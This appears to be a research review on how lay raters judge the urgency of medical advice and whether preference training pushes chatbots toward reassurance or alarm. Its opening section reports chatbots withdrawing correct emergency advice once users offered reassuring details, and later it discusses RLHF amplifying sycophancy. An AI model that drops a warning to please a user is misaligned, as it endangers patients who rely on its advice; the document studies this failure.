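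In several conversations, the chatbot first recognised an emergency but became less cautious when the user offered reassuring details. A woman 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less, and the chatbot told her to get urgent help. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, it agreed that this could be normal. Another woman was bleeding at 18 weeks. After she said that the bleeding had stopped and suggested that sex had caused it, the chatbot told her that light spotting was usually not a problem, and the conversation ended. In South Africa, a mother described signs of possible meningitis in a child with an ear infection. When she then said that light was bothering him less, the chatbot responded that this was a good sign and that the infection might be clearing.

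The users arguably did add some new clinical information, such as a few movements felt earlier in the day or bleeding that had stopped, although Mittal and colleagues say they added none. Neither fact made it safe to wait, but the chatbots responded as if it did.

In the Kenyan tests, the chatbot initially stuck to its emergency advice in only two of the nine scenarios in which the user played down symptoms. After the developers revised it, it stuck to that advice in all nine. The woman with the bleeding tried six arguments on the revised chatbot, including her lack of pain, her partner's absence and something she had read online, and each time it told her that she needed to be seen urgently.

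Some of the fixes had to be made in the software around the language model. That software closed the conversation whenever a user said something like "thanks", even if the chatbot had just warned of an emergency, and new instructions to the model could not correct this. The South African chatbot improved less. After its revision, it refused seven times to tell the mother that she could wait until morning, but it still undertriaged suspected meningitis because it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

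Nine scenarios are too few to estimate how often chatbots back down, and the simulated patients were instructed to push. Real patients might give up after one attempt or never answer the first warning. In the early Kenyan rounds, the chatbot also carried information over from one scenario to the next, and the researchers corrected this only before the final round. The before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of better safeguards with the effect of correcting the test.

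These conversations also don't show why the chatbots changed their advice, and training on people's ratings is only one possible cause. They do show a kind of undertriage that the single-message tests could not have detected. A chatbot that told the woman with the headache to go to hospital would count as correct in those tests, even if it withdrew that advice as soon as she replied that she gets migraines all the time.

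## How well lay people judge urgency themselves

A lay rater comparing the two headache replies has no reference level of urgency to check them against. If the rater doesn't know that a sudden headache with a stiff neck is an emergency, the choice will depend on tone, luck or how persuasive each reply is. Raters can reliably reward the right level of urgency only if they can recognise it, and in the best-known test lay people recognised it about six times in ten.

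### Two opposite errors

That test comes from Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*. They recruited 91 US adults without professional medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 45 vignettes of one to three sentences, 15 each describing cases that called for emergency care, nonemergency care and self-care. Participants earned $4, plus a $3 bonus if they got at least 58% right. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

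Average accuracy was 60.9%, when guessing at random would have given 33%. The published counts give this breakdown:

| Reference level | Chose emergency care | Chose nonemergency care | Chose self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 67.5% | 28.4% | 4.2% |
| Nonemergency care | 16.7% | 68.4% | 14.9% |
| Self-care | 4.1% | 49.2% | 46.7% |

Participants chose nonemergency care, which mostly means seeing a doctor without rushing, for almost half of cases, although it was right for only a third. They overestimated urgency about 1.5 times as often as they underestimated it, and only 7% of errors were off by two levels. Based on these averages, a lay person who misjudged the woman's headache would be much more likely to tell her to book an appointment than to stay in bed.

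*The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same answers as two yes-or-no decisions: whether a case needed emergency care, and whether it needed any professional care. Participants missed 32.5% of emergencies and wrongly treated 10.4% of the other cases as emergencies. They missed 9.5% of the cases that needed professional care and wrongly judged that 53.3% of the rest needed it. Lay people therefore seem to err on the side of seeing a doctor but to be too reluctant to go to hospital.

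Participants were also confident in most of their wrong judgements. They felt rather or very certain about 79% of them, compared with 83% of all judgements. Even when they were very certain, they were right only 72% of the time. Letting raters skip the cases they felt unsure about would therefore remove only about a fifth of these errors.

Men missed 37.8% of emergencies and women 24.4%, while age and education had no clear link with how cautious people were. The mix of men and women among raters might therefore affect which answers they rate highly, though the sample of 91 people is small.

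More than 90% of participants solved four of the vignettes, but fewer than 10% solved two others. Collecting more ratings averages out individual raters' errors, but it cannot correct an error that almost all of them make. If raters preferred whichever reply matched their own guess, most would favour the wrong reply to such a case, whether there were ninety raters or a thousand.

### Other cases and other ways of scoring

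Lay people did better in a survey by Levine and Mehrotra (2021), *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*. Each of 5,000 US adults read one of 48 vignettes and imagined it was happening to a close relative. They judged urgency correctly in 74.5% of cases, including 87.0% of emergencies and 69.3% of self-care cases. Twenty-one primary care doctors got 91.2% right.

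These scores come from more lenient grading than those in the smaller study. Levine and Mehrotra grouped emergency care with same-day care, and an appointment within a week with self-care. They did this partly because doctors did not consistently agree on which cases were emergencies and which could wait a few hours. A participant was therefore marked correct for choosing a same-day appointment for a heart attack, or an appointment within a week for a cold.

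The survey also suggests that people can sense danger without knowing its cause. Only 40% of participants included the right diagnosis among their three guesses for an emergency, compared with 67% for a self-care case. But their anxiety rose with the case's severity, from 2.6 out of 5 for self-care to 3.9 for emergencies. A rater who has never heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage may still find the woman's message alarming.

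Searching the internet did not help participants judge urgency. They searched for an average of 12 minutes, and their accuracy afterward was 74.1%. Most (87%) kept their first choice of care, and those who changed it were about as likely to switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Real patients seem to make similar mistakes. In *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021) studied 581 Canadians who had already gone to an emergency department or a family doctor. By the researchers' standard, 58% had chosen the right place, including 83% of those who went to a family doctor but only 32% of those who went to an emergency department.

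The standard was harsh because it relied on the eventual diagnosis and treatment, ignoring the symptoms that brought the patient in. Someone whose chest pain turned out to be harmless counted as having gone to the wrong place, even if any careful adviser would have sent them there. The study also left out people who stayed at home with an emergency, and the sickest patients often arrived by ambulance, bypassing the waiting room where the researchers recruited. The study is therefore better evidence of needless hospital visits than of how often people miss emergencies.

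### Lay people compared with apps and language models

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of triage advice. Overall accuracy was 47–62% for lay people and 58–76% for language models. Individual symptom apps ranged from 11.5% to 90%, so a person's choice of app could matter more than the choice between an app and their own judgement. The averages at three levels of urgency show where each did well:

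| Reference level | Symptom apps | Language models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Nonemergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

Lay people and language models recognised emergencies about equally often. But the models hardly ever recommended self-care, so they were worst at judging when it was enough, which lay people also found hardest. These were early models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer ones may do considerably better.

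Only four of the 19 studies tested lay people, and the columns come from different sets of cases. The reviewers found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the studies. The most common problem was that studies used clear-cut invented vignettes, which are usually easier to classify than the vague complaints people type into an app.

### What happens when people consult a chatbot

Raters have some help in judging a case, because the replies they read contain medical information. Good advice might teach a lay person enough to recognise it as good. Two randomised trials tested something close to this by measuring people's decisions after they consulted a chatbot.

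The larger trial, by Bean and colleagues, found that a chatbot could give opposite advice to two people with nearly the same headache. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of ten scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 answers per group.

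When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases on average and named at least one relevant condition in 94.9%. People using the same models chose the right disposition in less than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in less than 34.5%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a disposition, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

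All four groups tended to underestimate urgency. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant. The underestimation partly reflects the choice of cases, since the scenarios included a brain haemorrhage, a blood clot in the lung and pneumonia, but only a few minor complaints such as a cold. The same participants might have seemed overcautious if more of the cases had been minor.

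Many conversations went wrong at the start because the chatbot lacked necessary information. Of the 30 that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of it, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. The two people who got opposite advice about the haemorrhage both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one told to seek emergency care said the headache had come on suddenly. When other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, the chatbot's answers were narrow too.

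The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia.

Participants also had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 39% of them correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. This is worrying for preference data because raters also choose between suggestions. People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

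The models in this trial date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, and the participants were not ill or frightened. A better model could ask for the missing facts and give a clearer recommendation. But the trial gives reason to doubt that a model's score when tested alone predicts what people will do with it. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, much more often than the human participants did.

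The second trial avoided the problem of incomplete messages by giving participants finished answers to read. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 adults in Germany a vignette based on a real person's online request for advice. Participants judged its urgency, read an answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom app, and then judged the urgency again. Ada's answers raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's left it almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

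Participants' average accuracy did not change after they read ChatGPT's answer, but their judgements shifted towards more urgent care. They recognised 16.3% of self-care cases before reading the answer and 8.1% afterwards. Their recognition of emergencies rose from 68% to 91%, but the trial included too few emergencies to rule out chance. Most participants (83%) kept their first judgement, while 13% moved to more urgent care and 4% to less. The trial with Ada shows that lay people can learn from good advice, since their recognition of self-care cases rose from 13.1% to 36.9% after they read its answers.

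Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two systems. Participants readily accepted advice that fitted their own knowledge or experience. Advice that contradicted it sometimes confused them, and some chose more urgent care in response. One person was sure that a problem could wait, but became less sure when ChatGPT listed the worst possible causes first. These interviews suggest that a rater's own guess may influence the rating even after the rater reads a good explanation, although no participant was comparing two replies.

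### Why the resemblance to ChatGPT Health proves little

ChatGPT Health seems to make the same kinds of errors as lay people, but more often. It undertriaged 52% of clear emergencies and overtriaged 65% of home-care cases, compared with 32.5% and 53.3% for the lay participants. Both seldom or never sent a home-care case to an emergency department. The chatbot may have learned these errors from lay raters, but the similarity does not establish this.

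However, anyone who is unsure will tend to underrate emergencies and overrate self-care cases, because the scale has no level above emergency or below self-care. A person who picked one of three levels at random would undertriage two thirds of emergencies and overtriage two thirds of self-care cases, without any preference for calm or alarm. Choosing the middle level when in doubt would have a similar effect.

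The 22 older symptom apps that Schmieding and colleagues tested in 2020 show the same combination of errors. Many such apps follow fixed rules, so both errors can arise without training on people's preferences. None of the 22 was better than lay people at both deciding whether a case needed emergency care and deciding whether it needed any care.

Ramaswamy and colleagues offer another explanation. ChatGPT Health may favour middle levels of urgency because its training data contained too few very mild and very urgent cases. They tested the finished product, so their results can't distinguish this from the influence of raters. How closely the chatbot resembles lay people is also uncertain, because its emergency figure is based on two illnesses, the lay participants read different vignettes, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that measured undertriage changes with the format of the answer.

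Comparing individual cases would be more informative than comparing averages. If a chatbot had learned to judge urgency from lay raters, it should get the same cases right and wrong as lay people do. Schmieding and colleagues made this comparison for the symptom apps in their 2021 study and found little or no relationship within each level of urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not give their vignettes to lay people, so the same comparison isn't possible for ChatGPT Health. Even a close match would leave some doubt about whether the chatbot's errors came from lay raters, since both may underestimate an asthma attack because the man can still speak in full sentences.

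## Experiments in which lay people judged more and less urgent advice

No published experiment appears to have asked lay raters to choose between a reply saying that a symptom is not urgent and a reply advising a hospital visit, with both written in the same tone. That would be the most direct test of how they judge urgency. The closest experiments changed the urgency of the advice together with something else, or changed something related to urgency, such as the treatment, the accuracy or the tone.

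They also measured different things. A rater might find the hospital reply credible and still dislike it. Someone might trust a chatbot in general but ignore particular advice, or follow it reluctantly because they have no one else to ask. Preference data combine these reactions into one choice. Most of the experiments also had each person score one answer at a time, which can miss a preference that appears once people see the alternative, as happened with the product descriptions with and without a warning.

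### Chest pain that was probably acid reflux

The largest experiment, reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), showed 1,502 US adults a conversation in which a person with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. The researchers randomly assigned 755 participants to read a reply that told the person to seek emergency care immediately. The other 747 read a reply, which the researchers considered accurate, saying that a heart attack was unlikely in the circumstances and that the person should manage acid reflux.

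Participants rated the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5, and whether the person should take it from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). The reflux advice scored 0.48 points lower for credibility and 0.41 points lower for whether the person should take it. The researchers also varied the supposed source of the advice. Across the chest pain case and a second case about diet, advice attributed to a human nurse averaged 3.53 for credibility, against 3.13 for a specialised "AI nurse" and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Sending the person to hospital therefore raised credibility slightly more than attributing the advice to a human did.

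Participants did not reject the reflux advice. The published averages imply a credibility score of about 3.0 (moderate on the scale used), compared with about 3.5 for the emergency advice. When asked whether to take the reflux advice, participants gave an average rating of about 3.0 out of 4.

Suppose the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, as they did in another of the study's cases. With such a gap, a randomly chosen reader of the emergency advice would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the reflux advice about 61% of the time. If raters choosing between the two replies split the same way, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the emergency advice about 0.45 points ahead. But people who saw both replies might react differently. The reflux reply might draw their attention to the details that made a heart attack unlikely, or the emergency reply might frighten them into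 discounting those details.

The main difficulty is that the less urgent advice was also more surprising. Landrum and colleagues set out to vary whether advice matched common sense, and most people have learned to call an ambulance for chest pain. In the diet case, urgency played no part, yet participants still found advice for someone with high cholesterol 0.20 points more credible when it was to cut saturated fat than when it was to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates.

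So unexpected advice can lose credibility without being less urgent. The additional 0.28 points in the chest pain case may reflect a preference for caution when someone's heart may be failing, or a stronger prior belief about chest pain than about dairy products. The researchers favour a third explanation, that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. The experiment had only one case of each kind, so it cannot separate these explanations.

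### An app that always disagreed

In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) asked 494 US adults without professional medical training about a much less frightening complaint: a man had itchy, scaly skin between his toes. Participants first decided whether he needed health care or could look after himself. They then saw a results screen from a mock symptom app, which always recommended the opposite of their choice, and decided again.

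| | Chose self-care first, app advised health care (307 people) | Chose health care first, app advised self-care (187 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the app's advice | 76.5% | 79.7% |
| Average trust in the app, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Any difference in trust between the more and less urgent advice is probably small. Given the spread of the answers, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction would be surprising. The compliance figures are less precise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 4 percentage points in favour of the more urgent advice to 11 points in favour of the less urgent advice.

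Compliance is also weak evidence that participants liked the advice, because they earned an extra 18 pence if their final answer was correct. The correct answer was self-care, but they did not know that. Anyone who thought the app was more likely to be right than they were had a reason to follow its advice, even if they disliked it. This may help explain why 19 of the 34 people who had been completely certain of their first answer still changed it.

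Each participant's first answer determined whether they received the more urgent advice, so it was not randomised. Those told that self-care was enough had first wanted the man to see a professional, so they may have been more cautious to begin with. The self-care screen also correctly identified athlete's foot, while the other screen suggested psoriasis, which anyone who has had athlete's foot might doubt.

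The stakes were also low. Kopka and colleagues thought a person with athlete's foot could treat it at home without being careless or see a doctor without being overcautious. They point out that a mistake about emergency care would matter more, and that trust might then depend on whether the advice was more or less urgent.

### Agreement with the reader's own guess

The app always disagreed with participants, so any penalty for unexpected advice applied to both groups, and whether the advice was more or less urgent made no visible difference to trust. In the chest pain experiment, only the less urgent advice was unexpected, and it scored lower. Together, the two results suggest that people rate advice partly by whether it matches the level of care they already had in mind. This inference is tentative because the experiments differed in the symptom, the danger and the question asked.

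A small German-language experiment tested the effect of agreement more directly, though with diagnoses instead of levels of care. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people each read eight short cases, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that either confirmed or contradicted their choice. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction and in 1.2% after a confirmation.

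That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because people who have just been told they are right have no reason to change their minds. The confidence ratings are more informative. Participants' confidence barely moved when the recommendation disagreed with them but rose when it agreed, even though the agreement was worthless as evidence because the script confirmed whatever they had picked. If the woman with the headache already suspects a migraine, a chatbot that agrees could make her more certain of it and less likely to go to hospital.

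Röthlingshöfer and colleagues measured confidence in a diagnosis, not approval of the answer. They recruited mostly people they knew or could reach through friends, and no clinician checked the cases. They cite one study that did measure approval, in which mental health professionals and students rated a mock AI triage recommendation as more trustworthy when it matched their own first diagnosis. Those raters had more training than lay people, who may hold their first opinions less strongly.

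Surveys of telephone helplines suggest that real callers react to unmet expectations too. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that patients were less satisfied when they did not get what they expected, for example when they asked for a home visit and got a phone consultation.

Gustafsson, Martinsson and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of self‐care advice on patient satisfaction and healthcare utilization*, sent questionnaires to 500 people who had called a Swedish nurse line. Callers were less satisfied when the nurse recommended self-care instead of referring them to a GP, and those told to wait and see were also less satisfied than others. Yet whether callers felt reassured afterwards influenced their satisfaction more than any other part of the nurse's care. They evidently valued reassurance but not low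 urgency, and some may have found a GP appointment more reassuring. A chatbot developer who saw high ratings for "reassuring" answers could easily misread them as a preference for advice to stay at home.

People who are dissatisfied with less urgent advice may partly be dissatisfied with the adviser. *Triage and patient satisfaction among callers in Swedish computer-supported telephone advice nursing* describes 18 callers who received less urgent advice than they had expected and did not fully agree with it. The nurses who served them scored lower than their colleagues in an independent test of how nurses received callers and listened to them. Poor listening may therefore have caused some of the disagreement, but 18 callers are too few to show how much.

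If raters mainly reward agreement with their own expectations, their preference should vary with the symptom. Most would want the person with chest pain to go to hospital, but many might prefer the calm headache reply because they would also guess migraine. If raters have a general preference for caution, they should favour hospital in both cases. The chest pain experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict its result. A useful test would need emergencies that lay people tend to underrate. These are not rare, since lay participants in the best-known test of triage ability missed about a third of the emergencies.

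Expectation could also come from the conversation itself. Mittal and colleagues argue that a user who has just played down a symptom will find it helpful when the chatbot agrees, so the chatbot would get higher satisfaction scores for withdrawing a correct warning. They did not ask any real users to rate such a reply. Their argument fits the evidence on agreement, but a user who plays down a symptom may also be hoping that someone will insist on the warning.

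### A side-by-side choice in Bangalore

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, ran the experiment closest in form to preference data. They showed 200 adults on a large institutional campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts and asked which chatbot's advice they would accept. Each person saw three pairs, one each about a man with a cold, a toddler with diarrhoea and a young woman with tension headaches. Both chatbots in a pair asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis.

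They differed in treatment. One followed clinical guidelines and recommended, for instance, rest, fluids and steam inhalation for the cold, with paracetamol if the fever rose. The other recommended an antibiotic for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache, treatments that many Indian patients have come to expect but guidelines advise against.

Of the first 100 participants, 54 chose the overtreating chatbot in at least two of three comparisons, a majority too small to distinguish from an even split. Preferences differed widely by education. Of the 50 people with a university degree, 64% preferred the chatbot that followed guidelines, compared with 28% of the 50 with no education beyond school. Two companies could therefore train their chatbots in opposite directions by showing the same transcripts to raters with different levels of education.

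The researchers then showed another 100 people the overtreating chatbot beside a new version of the one that followed guidelines. The new version gave the same treatment but first explained why it differed from the usual one. For the cold, the note explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, which a cold is not. For the toddler, it acknowledged that antidiarrhoeal drugs work quickly but added that doctors do not recommend them for children under two. This time 85% of participants preferred the guideline advice. The published percentages make it possible to work out how often each person chose it:

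| Times a participant chose the guideline advice | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 11% | 43% |
| Two | 35% | 42% |
| One | 31% | 13% |
| None | 23% | 2% |

A reward model learns from individual choices, so the share of choices matters more than the share of people. The share of choices favoring the guideline advice rose from about 45% without the note to about 75% with it. This explanation of a sentence or two affected choices more than the difference in treatment did. If the three pairs are treated as one, the Bradley–Terry formula would score the guideline advice about 0.2 points below the alternative without the note and 1.1 points above it with the note.

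The note may have worked partly because it explained the fault in the treatment that the other transcript recommended, which gave participants an argument against one option and none against the other. Raghunath and colleagues never gave the overtreating chatbot a note. Some participants said that a stated reason let them check the advice, but another said that giving a rationale showed that the chatbot was educated. A fluent explanation of a bad recommendation might impress readers like that participant just as much.

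The experiment also concerned treatment, which is only loosely related to urgency. Neither chatbot told anyone to go to hospital or get help sooner. Participants who chose antibiotics wanted something done, and one complained that advice to rest was too passive. Someone who thinks this way might prefer the hospital reply to the calm one, because a scan is more of an intervention than drinking water. But taking a tablet at home offers quick relief with little effort, while a trip to the emergency department takes most of a night. People who prefer treatment could therefore favour a reply that advises the woman with the headache to stay at home and take a strong painkiller.

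An explanatory note might still help with triage. The reply to a person with a mild sore throat could mention that people often expect an antibiotic or a same-day appointment and explain why neither is needed. The reply advising the woman with the headache to go to hospital could explain why her symptoms make it unsafe to assume a migraine. No experiment has tested whether such notes change which level of urgency people prefer.

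### Inaccurate answers that people accepted

Two studies bear on whether lay raters notice when an answer is wrong. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. In the study's most relevant experiment, 96 lay people each read ten questions, with one answer to each, and imagined that they were the patient. They did not know who had written the answers.

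| Average judgement | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as they trusted doctors. Accurate AI answers scored slightly higher than inaccurate ones, by 0.20 points for trust and 0.26 for completeness, so the ratings may have reflected accuracy, but only weakly.

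The study offers weaker support for the claim that people would seek needless care. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the version published in 2025, repeats the claim that inaccurate answers led participants to "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". But the intention to seek care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer (p = 0.26). The researchers also did not assess which patients needed a visit, so some participants who said they would see a doctor may have been right to. The accurate and inaccurate AI answers were to different questions, so even a clear difference could have come from the symptoms rather than the advice.

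The answers came from a much older generation of models and averaged only about 40 words. More importantly for urgency, the physicians gave each answer a single accuracy rating, and the questions covered surgery and medication as well as symptoms. A low rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the advice about when to see a doctor was wrong.

A later survey found that lay people were considerably better at spotting bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot answers about five complaints. For each complaint, the researchers labelled two answers accurate and one inaccurate. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would follow the advice.

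| Complaint | Would follow the accurate answers | Would follow the inaccurate answer | Thought the inaccurate answer was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 5.23 and 5.58 | 3.75 | 27% |
| Rash | 4.59 and 5.94 | 2.87 | 22% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 5.26 and 4.88 | 3.71 | 36% |
| Heartburn | 5.49 and 5.10 | 2.44 | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 4.95 and 4.30 | 2.54 | 17% |

The inaccurate headache answer closely resembles the calm reply to the woman with the stiff neck. It attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. Participants were less willing to follow it than either of the accurate headache answers, which suggests that lay people don't automatically favor reassuring answers. But participants mistook it for accurate more often than any other inaccurate answer. About 36% thought it was accurate, 42% thought it was not, and the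 rest were undecided.

One of the accurate answers about chest pain was to call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency department immediately. It scored 5.23, more than twice the 2.44 for the inaccurate heartburn answer, which told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous. This difference does not establish a preference for urgency, because the two answers concerned different complaints and people may dislike such dismissive wording even when a symptom can wait. The highest score in the survey, 5.94, went to an answer about a rash, which the researchers had chosen as a harmless complaint.

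Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without asking a clinician to check them. They also showed everyone the scenarios in the same order, so participants may have become more suspicious over time. An AI tool wrote the answers and varied accuracy, tone and disclaimers together, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. Disclaimers, for example, had no consistent link with whether people would seek a second opinion. 89% said they would seek a second opinion after the advice to ignore heartburn, which carried a disclaimer, but the bad advice alone could account for that.

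### Whether tone changes the response to advice

The same survey shows why it is hard to hold tone equal. Participants' ratings of how confident each answer sounded did not closely follow its wording. A tentatively worded but accurate answer about chest pain scored 5.40 for confidence, while the flat assertion that heartburn is never dangerous scored only 4.00. Participants seem to have rated advice as more confident when they believed it.

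In Bangalore, too, one participant called the overtreating chatbot "more empathetic", although the transcripts differed only in the treatment. The cancer patients in Houston likewise found the doctor who gave better news more compassionate, although the two scripts were equally empathic. If raters perceive welcome advice as warmer, a rater who calls the calm headache reply kinder may be expressing relief at what it said.

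Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, tried to change the tone without changing the task. Their 49 lay participants, mostly women and people under 25, each discussed five cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to be either rational, explaining the purpose of its questions, or empathic, responding with sympathy. Participants marked the urgency of each case on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then calculated how far the advice had moved them:

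weight of advice = |final rating − first rating| / |advice − first rating|

Suppose a participant first rates a headache at 30, in the range for non-urgent care. If the chatbot advises emergency care, which counts as 87.5, and the participant moves to 66, the weight of advice is 36 / 57.5, or about 0.63. A value of 0 means that the participant did not move, and a value of 1 usually means full acceptance. The measure ignores the direction of movement, so a participant who moves away from the advice also gets a positive score.

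The average was 0.62 for the rational version and 0.63 for the empathic one. Ratings of advice quality, trust in the chatbot and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Participants' triage accuracy rose from 35% to 47% after the conversations, and the improvement did not differ significantly between versions.

Participants barely noticed the difference in warmth, so these results do not show that warmth is unimportant. They rated the empathic version 4.21 out of 5 for being responsive and warm and the rational version 3.99, a gap that could easily be chance. An automated classifier did find more empathy in the empathic version's messages, so the instructions changed the text but had little effect on how people experienced it. With 21 people in one group and 28 in the other, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

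Other changes in presentation had little effect on trust or decisions. In the athlete's foot trial, Kopka and colleagues added a picture of a doctor or an AI icon to some of the app's screens, and average trust stayed at 4.5. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues delivered their recommendations in either a lifelike voice with breaths and hesitations or a flat, mechanical one. Listeners noticed the difference, but it did not change how they responded to agreement or disagreement. Neither team asked which version people liked better, and raters might still choose a warmer reply even if it is no more persuasive.

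Gomez and colleagues asked about liking but did not separate participants' responses to more urgent advice from those to less urgent advice. Both versions of their chatbot also failed to identify cases where self-care was enough, so participants had little correct reassurance to judge in either tone.

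## Whether lay ratings would push a trained model toward reassurance or alarm

There is no direct test of which headache reply lay raters prefer, so predictions about training rest on arguments. Raters may reward comfort, which would teach a chatbot to undertriage, or caution, which would teach it to overtriage. Or they may reward whatever matches their own guess, which would teach it lay people's mistakes in both directions.

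These arguments share three assumptions. Much of the evidence comes from patients and callers, so it applies to raters only if a healthy person judging someone else's symptoms reacts much as a worried patient would. The arguments also assume that raters often fail to notice when advice is wrong, since otherwise they would reward the right level of urgency, and that their choices affect how the model is trained.

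### Comfort, caution and the rater's own guess

The comfort argument's first premise is that people rate good news more highly than bad. The Houston cancer patients mostly did, although their more optimistic doctor, unlike the calm headache reply, offered the possibility of treatment. But people don't need the hope of treatment to feel better, since the Dutch patients who saw their GPs were relieved simply to believe that their illness wasn't serious.

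The argument also assumes that less urgent advice is more comforting. The Swedish nurse line callers are a problem for that assumption, because they valued feeling reassured but were less satisfied when the nurse recommended self-care. Raters might react differently, since those callers still had the symptom after they hung up, whereas a rater is finished with a stranger's headache within minutes. But if raters differ from patients in this way, the Houston result may not apply to them either, because applying it assumes that raters resemble patients.

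The argument that lay ratings would push a model toward caution assumes that people consider a missed emergency much worse than a wasted trip. Few people would dispute this once they have thought of the emergency, but a rater who reads about a headache may think only of migraine. However, raters see both replies, and the one that advises going to hospital mentions a brain bleed.

The argument also assumes that this concern makes raters favour more urgent advice in general, but the evidence for that is thin. Participants in the chest pain experiment found the emergency advice more credible, but people in the athlete's foot trial trusted the more urgent advice about as much as the less urgent advice. Perhaps raters favour caution only when the stakes look high. That would explain the difference, but it would also limit the argument, because lay people don't always recognise an emergency.

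The matching argument assumes that raters form their own view of a case and then reward the reply that agrees with it. Most participants in the German trial did keep their first judgement of urgency after reading ChatGPT's answer. But most people in the athlete's foot trial switched to advice that contradicted them, which suggests that lay people might have no firm view and let the replies decide for them. Those participants, however, were offered a bonus for a correct answer and had only one piece of advice to consider, whereas a rater comparing two replies can often find one that agrees with their own first guess.

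Whether ratings favour reassurance or alarm could also depend on the user's own guess about the symptoms. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse why chatbots endorse users' false beliefs. A rater may like a reply because it supports the user, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions.

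Hired raters would teach a chatbot the average lay opinion of each complaint, while users who rated answers to their own questions could teach it to work out what each person hopes or fears, and to agree. Suppose one woman wrote that her headache was surely just stress, and another with identical symptoms wrote that she was terrified of a brain bleed. A chatbot trained on users' ratings in this way would tell the first to rest and the second to go to hospital.

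### How training enlarges a small preference

Training can make a model give the preferred reply almost every time even if raters prefer it only slightly, so none of the arguments depends on a strong preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the calm headache reply over the hospital reply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the calm reply's reward is then higher by ln(60/40), or 0.405.

Let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training worked perfectly, each reply's probability would be proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). For two replies, this means

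odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

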